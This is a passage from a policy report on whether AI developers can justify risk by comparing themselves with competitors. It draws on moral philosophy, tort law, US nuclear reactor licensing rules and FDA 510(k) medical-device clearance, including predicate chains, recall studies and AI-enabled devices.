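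Practice in other fields mostly supports Krueger. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more deaths. They note an exception in biosecurity, the field of Krueger's example, where the added risk of one more laboratory working with a virus can seem fairly low if several already do. But those laboratories work under strict official oversight, and nobody proposes that each should match the least careful of the others.

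In reply to the point about improving the odds, Krueger said he was objecting to how marginal risk had become an established concept that could justify unacceptable risk-taking, not to particular people's reasons for their work. He accepted the three-developer calculation as a correction to his arithmetic and agreed that dividing the total risk by the number of developers works better when the risks are smaller.

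Philosophers have studied this problem outside the context of AI. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to notice. Together, the presses cause agony. Parfit argues that each torturer still acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together harm people. He takes a similar view of two people who shoot someone at the same moment, even though the victim would have died if only one of them had fired.

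Some courts reason in a similar way. Under the usual "but-for" test, a defendant is liable only if the harm would not have happened without its conduct. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. If any one mine had protected its workers, exposure at the other four would still have made him or her ill, so no mine is liable under the test. To avoid that result, some jurisdictions set the test aside when several parties contribute to a harm, and would hold each company liable.

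An AI developer might face a similar claim if several models helped to produce the same harm, such as sexual images of someone who had not consented. Williams and colleagues add that a company would be in a particularly weak position if it had recognized a risk, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor, since it could hardly call the harm unforeseeable. They use the asbestos case as an analogy and do not offer a full legal analysis.

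The philosophical and legal arguments refute the claim that a contribution is acceptable because it is small or redundant, but they leave open the defence that it lowers the total harm or risk. A torturer whose button reduced the victims' pain would have a good defence, and so would a developer that could show its presence made catastrophe less likely. The developer would need evidence of its own effect on its rivals, which a comparison of models does not provide.

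### One defector, and what coordination would change

When developers compare themselves with competitors, the least careful one can set the standard for the rest. Williams and colleagues warn that if one company abandons shared safety norms, many others could lower their safeguards at about the same time to avoid a commercial disadvantage. Suppose that five companies each block 95% of dangerous requests, and one of them cuts this to 60%. The other four could drop to 65% and still truthfully say that they were safer than the worst. Attackers who did not know about the first company's model could then try four better-known models with weakened safeguards.

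The process may start before any company has weakened its safeguards. If one company wrongly concludes that a rival has done so and weakens its own in response, the next company to check will find a real case of weakened safeguards.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to limit this in its original proposal for safety frameworks, which it developed with Karnofsky in 2023. Under its suggested escape clause, a developer could continue if competitors were creating unacceptable risks, but only after exhausting other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal overestimated how clearly tests would reveal danger. He fears that if a company invoked the clause and nobody reacted, other developers would learn that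 they could scrap such commitments as soon as they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also argue that the clause gives a company an incentive to claim that the added risk is small even when it isn't.

Coordination would change the calculation. In the original three-developer example, one company stopping alone reduces the chance of catastrophe by 2.9 points, two stopping together reduce it by 17.3, and all three reduce it by 89.3. The marginal figure for one company is therefore almost useless for estimating the value of an agreement. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each company's risks may be unavoidable for the others, including Anthropic, but the companies could avoid all of these risks by acting together.

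Whether they would do so depends on what each one wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the others do, even though all would prefer mutual restraint. In a stag hunt, each party prefers restraint as long as the others show it too, so trustworthy assurances may be enough. Krueger suggests that very high risks make the problem more like a stag hunt, because no developer should want to take a gamble that is likely to kill everyone, including itself. Karnofsky strongly believes that the situation in early 2026 did not even fit the prisoner's dilemma, since some companies would have treated any rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, voluntary promises would restrain only the developers that least need restraining, and an outside party would have to enforce an agreement on the others.

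Anthropic similarly thinks it would be best for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers, deciding which companies must make a case that their systems are safe and whether that case is adequate. An overseer with access to every company could also check the comparisons that competitors now make with partial information. Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic's own logic implies that it should push harder for stronger regulation than it appears to, though they recognize that the political environment makes this difficult.

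One critic in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Karnofsky treats political will as outside developers' control, when leading companies could help create it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A defender replies that Anthropic already does a lot to promote outside auditing and legislation, including publishing its risk assessments and stating which safeguards the whole industry would need. The disagreement matters to the marginal argument because a company that could change what its competitors are allowed to do cannot treat their behaviour as a fixed part of the baseline.

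## US nuclear licensing: a limit on the total and on each increase

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the country's reactors. Since 1998, when a plant's owner has proposed a change that affects safety, such as testing a pump less often, the NRC has considered both how much risk the change would add and how high the reactor's total risk already is. US air-quality law also combines a ceiling on pollution with limits on increases, but the nuclear criterion is closer to the problem in AI because it deals with rare disasters whose probability nobody can observe directly.

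### From safety goals to numerical limits

*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the NRC's safety goals to the recommendations of the presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The final goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, were that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals, and that cancer deaths from reactor operations should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). If other causes of cancer kill 2 people in 1,000 each year, for example, the limit for reactors is 2 in a million.

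The word "additional" makes this a marginal goal, measured against a baseline of life without the plant. That baseline includes no risk from the reactor, so the NRC could turn the goal into an absolute limit for each reactor.

Estimating deaths requires assumptions about weather, population and evacuation, so the NRC usually relies on two simpler measures. Core damage frequency, a proxy for the risk of cancer deaths, is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the fuel. Large early release frequency, a proxy for the risk of early deaths, includes only the accidents in which radioactive material escapes rapidly from the containment building, before emergency measures can protect people nearby.

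Engineers estimate both with a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that traces what could follow from each thing that can go wrong. In an example with invented figures, a plant loses outside electricity once in 50 years, its backup generators then fail one time in 1,000, and all other ways of cooling the core then fail together one time in ten. Multiplying these gives 2 core-damage accidents per million reactor-years. If the containment fails early in a tenth of those accidents, this sequence of failures also contributes 2 early releases per 10 million reactor-years. Adding up all such sequences, including those that begin with fires, floods and earthquakes, gives the reactor's totals.

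If the owner tested the generators less often and this doubled their chance of failure to 2 in 1,000, core damage frequency would rise by 2 in a million and early release frequency by 2 in 10 million.

### The acceptance regions

Under the third revision of Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the NRC judges such a request against the following limits, all per reactor-year.

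| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in early release frequency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None, or a decrease | None, or a decrease | Meets the risk guideline |
| Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Eligible whatever the total, unless it may be considerably above the ceiling |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Eligible only if the total is below the ceiling |
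| Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Not normally eligible |

The ceiling is 1 in 10,000 for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for early releases. A change must satisfy both sets of limits, so one that weakens the containment can fail on early releases even if it doesn't affect the chance of core damage. The NRC treats the boundaries as approximate and reviews an application more closely as its figures approach them.

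The table below applies the core-damage limits to two invented reactors.

| Application | Total before the change (per 100,000 reactor-years) | Increase | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: test generators less often | 3 | 0.2 | Eligible |
| B: same change, riskier reactor | 12 | 0.2 | Ineligible because of the total |
| C: minor change, riskier reactor | 12 | 0.05 | Eligible, but the NRC may ask why the owner isn't reducing the total |
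| D: major change, safer reactor | 3 | 2 | Not normally eligible because of the increase |

Applications A and B add the same risk, so they would get the same result under a purely marginal criterion. Application D would pass a purely absolute criterion, because it would leave the reactor at half the ceiling. The rule also lets the owner of the riskier reactor propose an improvement that leaves the total risk above the ceiling, which a simple absolute criterion would not allow.

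The limits on each increase in core damage risk and on the total are the same as in the earlier series of invented AI releases. A reactor owner who started from 2 in 100,000 and kept making the largest permitted changes would therefore reach the limit on the total after about eight changes.

The NRC says in the guide that it could in theory have let owners remove every measure not needed for "adequate protection", the minimum level of safety it must ensure regardless of cost. It chose to allow only small increases in risk because the estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry. Limiting each step also means that if the model behind one change is wrong, the error can use up only part of the margin, and operators have a chance to notice it before they make the next change.

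### Very small increases and the record of past changes

The ceiling is weaker for very small increases. Suppose an owner makes a series of changes that each add 0.09 in 100,000, just below the level at which the NRC requires an estimate of the total. Starting from 2 in 100,000, the total would reach the ceiling after 89 changes, and the ninetieth would not automatically fail. The owner in application B could also divide the change into three parts that add about 0.07 each. For such small increases, the rule is close to a marginal criterion with a rolling baseline, because the risk assessment is supposed to describe the current plant, including all earlier changes.

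The NRC guards against this in several ways. Licensees, the companies that hold the operating licences, should report the calculated effect of each submitted change that they have not yet added to their base model. When an application comes near the limits, they should also describe the cumulative effect of earlier changes and the trend in both measures. If signs such as a history of safety problems at the plant suggest that the total is considerably above the ceiling, the NRC expects the licensee to focus on reducing risk. The record of past changes is also meant to show that the licensee does not use risk assessment only "to systematically increase risk".

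A licensee may submit changes that reduce risk together with changes that increase it. The NRC then looks at each change as well as their combined effect. It does not let a licensee offset an increase in risk from fairly likely events, such as a ruptured steam generator tube, with a decrease in risk from unlikely ones, such as an earthquake. Risk estimates for rare events are usually less certain, so the calculated decrease might not be real.

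These provisions depend on judgement. "Considerably" has no numerical definition, and the guide is not binding, so a licensee may use another method that satisfies the NRC. The two-part criterion is therefore strict for moderate increases, but it relies on the regulator to notice a pattern of very small ones.

### What the numbers leave out

A change that satisfies the risk limits must still meet four other principles. It must comply with existing regulations, unless the licensee requests an exemption, and it must preserve defence in depth, maintain safety margins and include a monitoring plan.

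Defence in depth means having several layers of protection, so that one failure does not lead to disaster. The NRC describes four layers: a robust plant, systems that prevent core damage, a containment that holds radioactive material if those systems fail, and measures such as evacuation that protect people if the material escapes. A licensee should keep a reasonable balance among the layers and should not rely too heavily on procedures to compensate for weaker equipment. Defence in depth protects against failures that nobody has thought of and that are therefore missing from the risk model. Safety margins similarly protect individual components. A pipe that can withstand more pressure than engineers expect will still work if their estimate is somewhat too low.

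After approval, the licensee must monitor whether its assumptions hold. If it expected valves to remain reliable with fewer tests, it has to track how often they fail, find the causes and correct them. Where the uncertainty is high, the NRC expects the change to be phased in more slowly. Its main concern is that a change affecting a whole class of equipment could make many parts fail for the same reason, which would invalidate a model that treats the failures as mostly independent.

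### How the rule works in practice

Licensees have used the approach to test valves less often, inspect pipes on a different schedule and keep equipment out of service longer during repairs. They have also used it to reduce how often they do the containment leak test, in which operators pressurise the building and measure how much air escapes. Plants once did this about three times in ten years, and the NRC has since let many of them wait fifteen years between tests. The test does little to prevent core damage, so the early-release limits matter most. Applicants typically calculate the increase in risk from the original schedule as well as from the current one. The original schedule serves as a fixed baseline, so a large extension can't avoid scrutiny by being split into two modest ones.

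The approvals show that regulators and companies can use a two-part criterion for decades. They are weaker evidence that total risk has stayed low, because the risk estimates come from the same models that supported the applications. The NRC also lets licensees keep their monitoring results on site for inspection rather than report them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the cumulative effect.

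Well before the 2018 revision of the guide, a report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, called the results of plant risk studies unrealistic. It objected, among other things, that the studies covered only damage to the reactor core, although used fuel in storage pools is also a serious hazard. The NRC acknowledges more broadly that such studies are incomplete. For instance, analysts have no accepted way to calculate how much poor management adds to the risk.

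Such omissions affect the two parts of the criterion differently. Suppose a model puts a reactor's total at 6 in 100,000 but misses sources that add another 5 in 100,000. The true total of 11 in 100,000 exceeds the ceiling, but the reactor appears to be well below it. The estimated increase from a proposed change may still be right if the change doesn't affect the missing sources, because they add the same amount to the total before and after. The NRC likewise says that decisions based only on the change in risk should involve fewer modelling uncertainties than decisions based on the total.

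### Changes that need no prior approval

The NRC reviews applications under Regulatory Guide 1.174, but licensees make many smaller changes on their own authority. Which changes they may make this way is set by 10 CFR 50.59, *Changes, tests, and experiments*, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A licensee needs approval if a change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents already analysed, the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions, or the consequences of either.

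This is a marginal test with no limit on the reactor's total risk. Its baseline is the plant's safety analysis report, including changes made since the last update, so the baseline moves with each change. Licensees must keep written evaluations and send the NRC brief descriptions of their changes at least every 24 months. The NRC can therefore examine how the changes add up, but often only after they are in place.

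Four other conditions cover changes that the marginal test could miss. A licensee needs approval if a change would make a new type of accident possible, however unlikely, or allow important equipment to fail with a new kind of result. It also needs approval to exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material. Finally, it needs approval to change the approved method of calculation, unless the new results are more cautious or essentially the same. Without this last condition, a licensee could hide an increase by switching to a more favourable method.

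The meaning of "minimal" caused disagreement when the NRC rewrote the regulation in 1999. The staff proposed to let the consequences of an accident increase by up to 10% of the gap between the calculated value and the regulatory limit, with a second cap that could stop increases sooner. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's independent panel of experts, objected in a letter that nobody had properly justified the 10% figure, even though the staff and industry agreed on it. The committee also wanted a clearer account of how the NRC would manage incremental changes.

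The 10% figure may have been arbitrary, but because each increase is limited to a fraction of the remaining gap, repeated increases never reach the limit. Suppose the calculated radiation dose from an accident is 5 units and the limit is 25. The first change can add up to 2, which is 10% of the gap of 20. If it does, the second can add up to 1.8. After n changes of the maximum size, the remaining gap is 20 × 0.9ⁿ, so the dose is about 18 after ten changes and about 22.6 after twenty. A rule that let each change add 10% of the current risk would not cap the total.

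### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations. A rule the NRC proposed in July 2026, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let licensees use risk assessments to show that a change under 10 CFR 50.59 is minimal. According to *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, each change would have to add less than 5 in 10 million to core damage frequency and less than 5 in 100 million to early release frequency. The totals would have to stay below the ceilings in Regulatory Guide 1.174.

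The proposal would therefore extend the two-part criterion to changes that companies approve themselves. It would be stricter than the guide in applying the ceiling to even the smallest increase. But a company starting at 2 in 100,000 could make about 160 changes just below the permitted size, all without prior approval, before reaching the ceiling. The accuracy of the company's own model would matter much more than it does now. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the rulemaking in general, but notes that using the models this way raises questions about their quality, their uncertainty and the effect of updating them. It also warns that the breadth and speed of the reforms could produce contradictions.

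A second change to the regulation would let licensees use new calculation methods without prior review if they have an approved programme for checking their models. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC argues that modern methods are more realistic and that companies currently need licence amendments just to adopt better tools. The complaint is reasonable, but the present restriction also protects the baseline. If a company introduces a new model and a plant change together, the NRC will need to know how much of the difference in risk comes from each. The NRC aimed to finish the rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

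In June 2026 the NRC (2026) also endorsed a risk-informed alternative to the criteria of 10 CFR 50.59, in its new Regulatory Guide 1.261. In November it published new hearing procedures, which put some increases in reactor power on the fastest of three tracks, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC has proposed to drop the principle that radiation doses should be as low as reasonably achievable, and to rely more on explicit numerical limits. That would weaken the pressure on operators to reduce doses further than the limits require.

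Meanwhile, the NRC is losing staff. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* quotes NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell telling Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks". The White House budget proposal for 2027 would cut almost 200 more full-time jobs. If companies approve more of their own changes, the NRC will depend more on later inspections to find mistakes, and it may have fewer experienced people to do those inspections.

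### Whether AI has what the rule needs

The nuclear rule depends on an estimate of total risk. Reactor engineers have decades of records on equipment failures, shared standards for risk assessment and outside reviewers who check the models. AI developers have little comparable data and must also predict the behaviour of attackers who adapt. Koessler and colleagues, who compare AI with nuclear power and other regulated industries, prefer capability thresholds for now, partly because estimates of AI risk are less dependable.

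Responsibility is also simpler to assign for a reactor. One licensee controls the plant, and another company's decisions don't normally change its core damage frequency. The NRC gives each reactor its own ceiling, so it doesn't have to divide a permitted total among companies. When AI developers share a limit on total risk, one developer can use up the allowance another was counting on.

AI regulators could copy that approach, but the combined risk would still grow with the number of systems. If a hundred reactors, roughly the size of the US fleet, all operated at the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 per year, the country could expect one core-damage accident per century. The NRC's safety goals concern the risk to individuals, and a distant plant adds little to the risk for someone who already lives near one. A loss-of-control event could affect everyone wherever it began, so a limit on each AI system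 would give much less protection than it does for reactors.

The rule also needs a regulator that can see changes, either beforehand or in records afterwards, and require corrections. No single body can see every AI developer's changes, and even one that could would not always be able to correct a mistake. A plant owner who finds that valves are failing can return to the old test schedule, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it after release.

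## US medical devices: clearance by comparison with earlier devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets most new medical devices onto the market because they resemble older ones. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with a still older device. Congress created this route in 1976, and it is known as 510(k) after the section of the law that requires manufacturers to notify the FDA.

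In the terms used for AI, this is a marginal criterion with a rolling baseline and a permitted increase in risk of about zero. Unlike the criterion for nuclear reactors, it sets no ceiling on total risk. The FDA has used this route for fifty years and publishes many of its decisions, so researchers can trace individual devices back through the earlier ones they were compared with.

### How the FDA clears a device

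The 1976 law divides devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes tongue depressors, Class II includes powered wheelchairs and Class III includes implantable pacemakers (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021, *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*). Most Class I devices are exempt from review, and Class II devices typically go through 510(k). Class III devices normally need premarket approval, which is closer to an absolute criterion because the manufacturer must show that the device is reasonably safe and effective in its own right, usually with a clinical trial.

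The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) explains why Congress made exceptions. Existing devices stayed on the market because they could not be withdrawn from hospitals while the FDA reviewed them. New devices that were substantially equivalent to them could also go on sale, because otherwise the makers of the existing devices would have had the market to themselves while their competitors waited for approval.

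FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) sets out the decision as a series of questions:

1. Is the predicate legally marketed?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics? If so, the new device is substantially equivalent.
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If they do, the FDA cannot clear the device.
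5. If the questions are the same, are the manufacturer's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer compares a knee implant that has a new coating with a predicate knee implant that has a different one. The intended use is the same, but the technology is different. The FDA would ask whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. Both questions also apply to the predicate, so the new implant can go on to testing. If a hip implant already uses the new coating, the manufacturer may use the same test methods.

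A device goes into Class III automatically if it has no suitable predicate or raises different questions of safety and effectiveness from its predicate. Its manufacturer must then seek premarket approval or, if the risk is low enough, request a "De Novo" review, which does not require a predicate. A manufacturer whose application failed only because it lacked enough data can apply again.

### What equivalence does not show

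Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after the wire connecting her pacemaker to her heart failed. The FDA had cleared the wire through its 510(k) process in November 1982, about a month after Medtronic notified the agency. Medtronic argued that this clearance protected it from her state-law claim of negligent design. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because the 510(k) process was "focused on equivalence, not safety". Clearance meant that the wire was no more dangerous than one sold before 1976, and nobody had established that the older wire was safe.

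Bexis (2017), a blogger who writes from the defence side of such lawsuits, objects that the Court was at best describing the process of the 1980s. The FDA maintains that safety underlies every 510(k) decision, and it can ask for clinical data when a comparison of designs is not enough. Modern reviews examine safety more closely than the Court's phrase suggests. But the FDA still calls the standard comparative, and it relies partly on its earlier conclusion that the predicate was reasonably safe. If that conclusion was wrong, the FDA can repeat the mistake even when it compares the devices carefully.

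Critics use the term "predicate creep" for a chain of comparisons in which each device differs slightly from the one before, until the latest has little in common with the first. The differences add up, as they do under any rolling baseline. The manufacturer also chooses the predicate, which can keep the standard at an outdated level as well as let it drift. Suppose, with invented figures, that four hip implants on sale fail within five years in 2%, 3%, 4% and 8% of patients. A new implant that fails in 8% of patients would be as safe as the worst of them, even though most surgeons already have something better.

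Combining features from several predicates can also create a risk that none of them had. The FDA lets a manufacturer combine features of devices that share an intended use. For example, a new dialysis catheter may have a tip like one predicate's and an external part like another's. The FDA does not allow a "split predicate", in which a manufacturer takes the intended use from one device and the technology from another with a different use.

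A recalled device can usually still serve as a predicate. The law excludes a device only if the FDA itself removed it from the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated. Manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so these recalls do not trigger the exclusion. Yale Daily News (2023) describes this as a loophole.

### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-known such chain led to the ASR XL, a DePuy hip implant in which a metal ball moves against a metal socket. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, used FDA records to trace its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. They note that many of the predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results.

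The review that cleared DePuy's ASR XL hip implant focused on a porous surface that bone could grow into, metal-on-metal contact, and a ball 57 to 63 mm across. No earlier implant had combined all three, and the ball was larger than those of the predicate hips. The review still compared selected features with those of earlier devices. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, citing data that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years.

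In May 2011, the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to carry out follow-up studies, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). By then many patients had the implants. The agency had long classed these hips as high-risk (Class III), but the law lets manufacturers keep using 510(k) for a Class III device type that predates 1976 until the FDA issues an order requiring premarket approval. The FDA did not issue that order for total metal-on-metal hips until 2016. Such delays were not unusual. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a 2012 review, cites a government audit that found the FDA had cleared 228 Class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007.

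Ardaugh and his co-authors chose this lineage because it had ended badly, so it isn't evidence of how often chains of predicates produce dangerous devices. It also doesn't show the effect of small steps alone, because the larger ball and the new combination of features were substantial changes, and the comparison failed to reveal what they would do in patients. In an interview with UCSF (2013), Redberg proposed requiring randomized clinical trials for high-risk devices, because even premarket approval does not always involve such a trial.

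### Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weakened tissue, offers a less selective test. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (Zargar and Carr, 2018) traced the ancestry of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, as far back as public records allowed. A typical new mesh cited just one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. The immediate predicates had entered the market only 4.5 years earlier on average.

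Zargar and Carr traced 52 of the 74 meshes with a named predicate back to products sold before 1976. The other 22 could be traced only as far as a device with no published predicate. Nearly all the devices in the network descended from six pre-1976 meshes, one of which, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each, and Zargar and Carr found no clinical data in the public record for any of them.

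Three meshes in the network had been recalled for flaws in design or materials that caused serious harm. Each had been on sale for three to five years before its recall, long enough for other manufacturers to use it as a predicate. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16%, descended from at least one of the three, and five descended from all three. Withdrawing a predicate doesn't affect devices the FDA has already cleared by comparison with it. The public summaries list only a device's immediate predicates, so a doctor can't easily see whether it descends from a recalled one.

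Zargar and Carr measure how far a flaw could have spread, and they accept that the inheritance of flaws is hard to quantify. A new mesh descended from a recalled one might not have the same flaw, because it could use a different material or a corrected design.

The FDA can remove a whole type of device from this clearance route, though the process is slow. In 2014, after a rise in reports of complications, it began moving meshes for pelvic organ prolapse into Class III. In 2019 it ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling mesh for repairing prolapse through the vagina.

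### What recall studies can measure

Studies of recalls cover many more devices than the lineages do. The FDA uses the term "Class I recall" for problems likely to cause serious harm or death. (The term is unrelated to device Class I, which contains the safest products.) Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, examined 113 Class I recalls from 2005 to 2009. Eighty of the devices, or 71%, had come through 510(k), 21 had premarket approval, and eight were exempt from review. The researchers concluded that the process needed reform.

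The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices used each route. If 99% of devices came through 510(k) and every device were equally risky, 99% of recalls would involve 510(k) devices. Dubin and colleagues provided these numbers. They identified every device that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or originally approved from 2008 to 2017 and followed these devices to the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
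|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Class I recall at least once | 0.8% | 5.2% |

The 510(k) devices accounted for 99% of the devices and 97% of the recalls. After allowing for time on the market, Dubin and colleagues found, contrary to their expectations, that devices with premarket approval were recalled at 2.7 times the rate of 510(k) devices, and at 7.3 times the rate when counting only Class I recalls.

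This does not show that premarket approval makes devices more dangerous. Devices go through it because they are high-risk, and the FDA often monitors them more closely afterwards. A fault in a pacemaker is also more likely to kill someone than a fault in a wheelchair. To separate the effect of the route from that of the device type, researchers would need similar devices that went through different routes, which are uncommon because the law assigns routes by risk.

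The result also depends on what counts as a device. Manufacturers with premarket approval can file supplements to change their products, often with little or no clinical evidence. Dubin and colleagues counted only original approvals, as the FDA does. An earlier study reported nearly 6,000 approved devices and a 0.45% chance of a Class I recall, but Dubin and colleagues suspect it counted supplements as separate devices. Studies have found medians of between 6.5 and 50 supplements per device, so incremental changes can accumulate under premarket approval too, until a product is essentially different from the one the FDA approved.

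Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 looked at predicates directly. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia and colleagues examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had a Class I recall from 2017 to 2021. They could identify predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44%) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Because the sample excludes devices that were never recalled, this percentage does not show whether devices with recalled predicates are recalled more often. Kadakia and colleagues therefore also compared descendants of recalled predicates with descendants of matched predicates. Descendants of recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

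That is a large difference, and matching makes it more informative than a simple count of recalls. But some kinds of device may be prone to failure for reasons unrelated to ancestry. If matching did not fully account for this, recalls of predicates and their descendants would tend to occur together even without an inherited flaw. Hospitals might also watch a device more closely after problems with its predecessor. A recalled predicate is a useful warning sign under any of these explanations.

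Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) describes the larger study, led by Alexander Everhart, of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, 11.4% of them had had a Class I or II recall. Devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8), though fewer than 1% of devices cited that many. Devices that cited more predicates of any kind also had somewhat more recalls, which fits the worry about unusual combinations of features.

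Neither study shows whether risk rises from one generation of devices to the next. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same harm in the same way along a whole chain of devices. Recalls are a poor substitute because they cover only problems that someone noticed and acted on, and people are more likely to notice problems with a widely used device.

### The defence of the route and attempts to repair it

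In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the first 35 years of 510(k) clearance and recommended phasing it out, but the FDA kept it. The Institute reasoned that comparison with devices nobody had properly assessed could not establish safety. It did not claim that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, defends clearance by comparison as the right approach for most devices and estimates that 98% of those needing premarket review use it. Most cleared devices cause no serious trouble. In Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, only 11 of 3,194 cleared devices (0.3%) had a Class I recall. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, one of Everhart's co-authors, says the route encourages innovation and competition, and would add guidance rather than abolish it. Requiring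 a trial for every modified wheelchair would delay improvements and might leave patients with an older, worse product.

A low recall rate is good evidence that the route works for most products, but it doesn't reflect how many patients received the recalled devices. About 93,000 people worldwide had received the ASR XL or a closely related implant by the time DePuy recalled the devices. The rate is also little help in determining whether a rare serious failure came from a flaw inherited from an earlier device.

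The FDA has tried to get manufacturers to choose better predicates. In 2018 it said that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, and it considered publishing a list of the devices cleared this way. Everhart's results give only weak support to a rule based on age, since devices whose newest predicate was older had slightly fewer recalls. In 2023 the FDA's draft guidance instead recommended predicates that perform well, have no unresolved safety problems and have not had a design-related recall. The FDA also drafted guidance on when manufacturers need clinical data. Even final guidance is not binding, so manufacturers could still legally cite a recalled predicate under either document.

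Since 2019 the FDA has also let makers of some well-understood devices show that the devices meet fixed performance criteria, instead of testing them directly against a predicate. The legal standard is still equivalence, but these criteria stay the same when the FDA clears a slightly worse device.

### AI-enabled devices

The FDA uses the same route for medical software that uses AI, most of which helps doctors read scans. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 such devices up to 2023, 96.7% of which were cleared through 510(k). Randomized trials were reported for only six of the devices.

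In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), Muehlematter and colleagues traced the chains of predicates behind the AI-enabled devices cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of the devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI. In radiology, the AI's task frequently changed along the chain, which the researchers consider a safety concern. For instance, a chain could run from software that displays scans, to software that measures what they show, to software that flags suspected tumours. Few recalls so far appeared to involve the AI itself, although many of the devices were new.

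Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that 159 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorized in 2024 used 510(k). Their predicates had been on the market for a median of 2.2 years, about half the average for surgical mesh. At that pace, a chain of predicates could pass through four or five generations in a decade, and a manufacturer might cite a predicate before anyone had much experience using it. About 65% of the predicates used AI themselves. Only 14 of the 141 predicates were cited for more than one new device that year, so there was no small group of well-studied products to compare the rest against.

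The public summaries often lack the figures needed for a comparison. Only 49 of the 168 devices reported both sensitivity, the share of real cases that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly identifies as healthy. Two products that descend from the same predicate can also give different results for the same patient. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* (2026), a review of software that analyses plaque in heart arteries, notes that clearance does not show that competing products give comparable measurements, or that patients benefit.

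Manufacturers can now ask the FDA to authorize specified software updates in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets limits on later changes during the original review, whereas an ordinary chain of clearances lets each version become the starting point for the next. In 2024, 28 of the 168 devices had such a plan.

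## Environmental assessment: significance and cumulative effects

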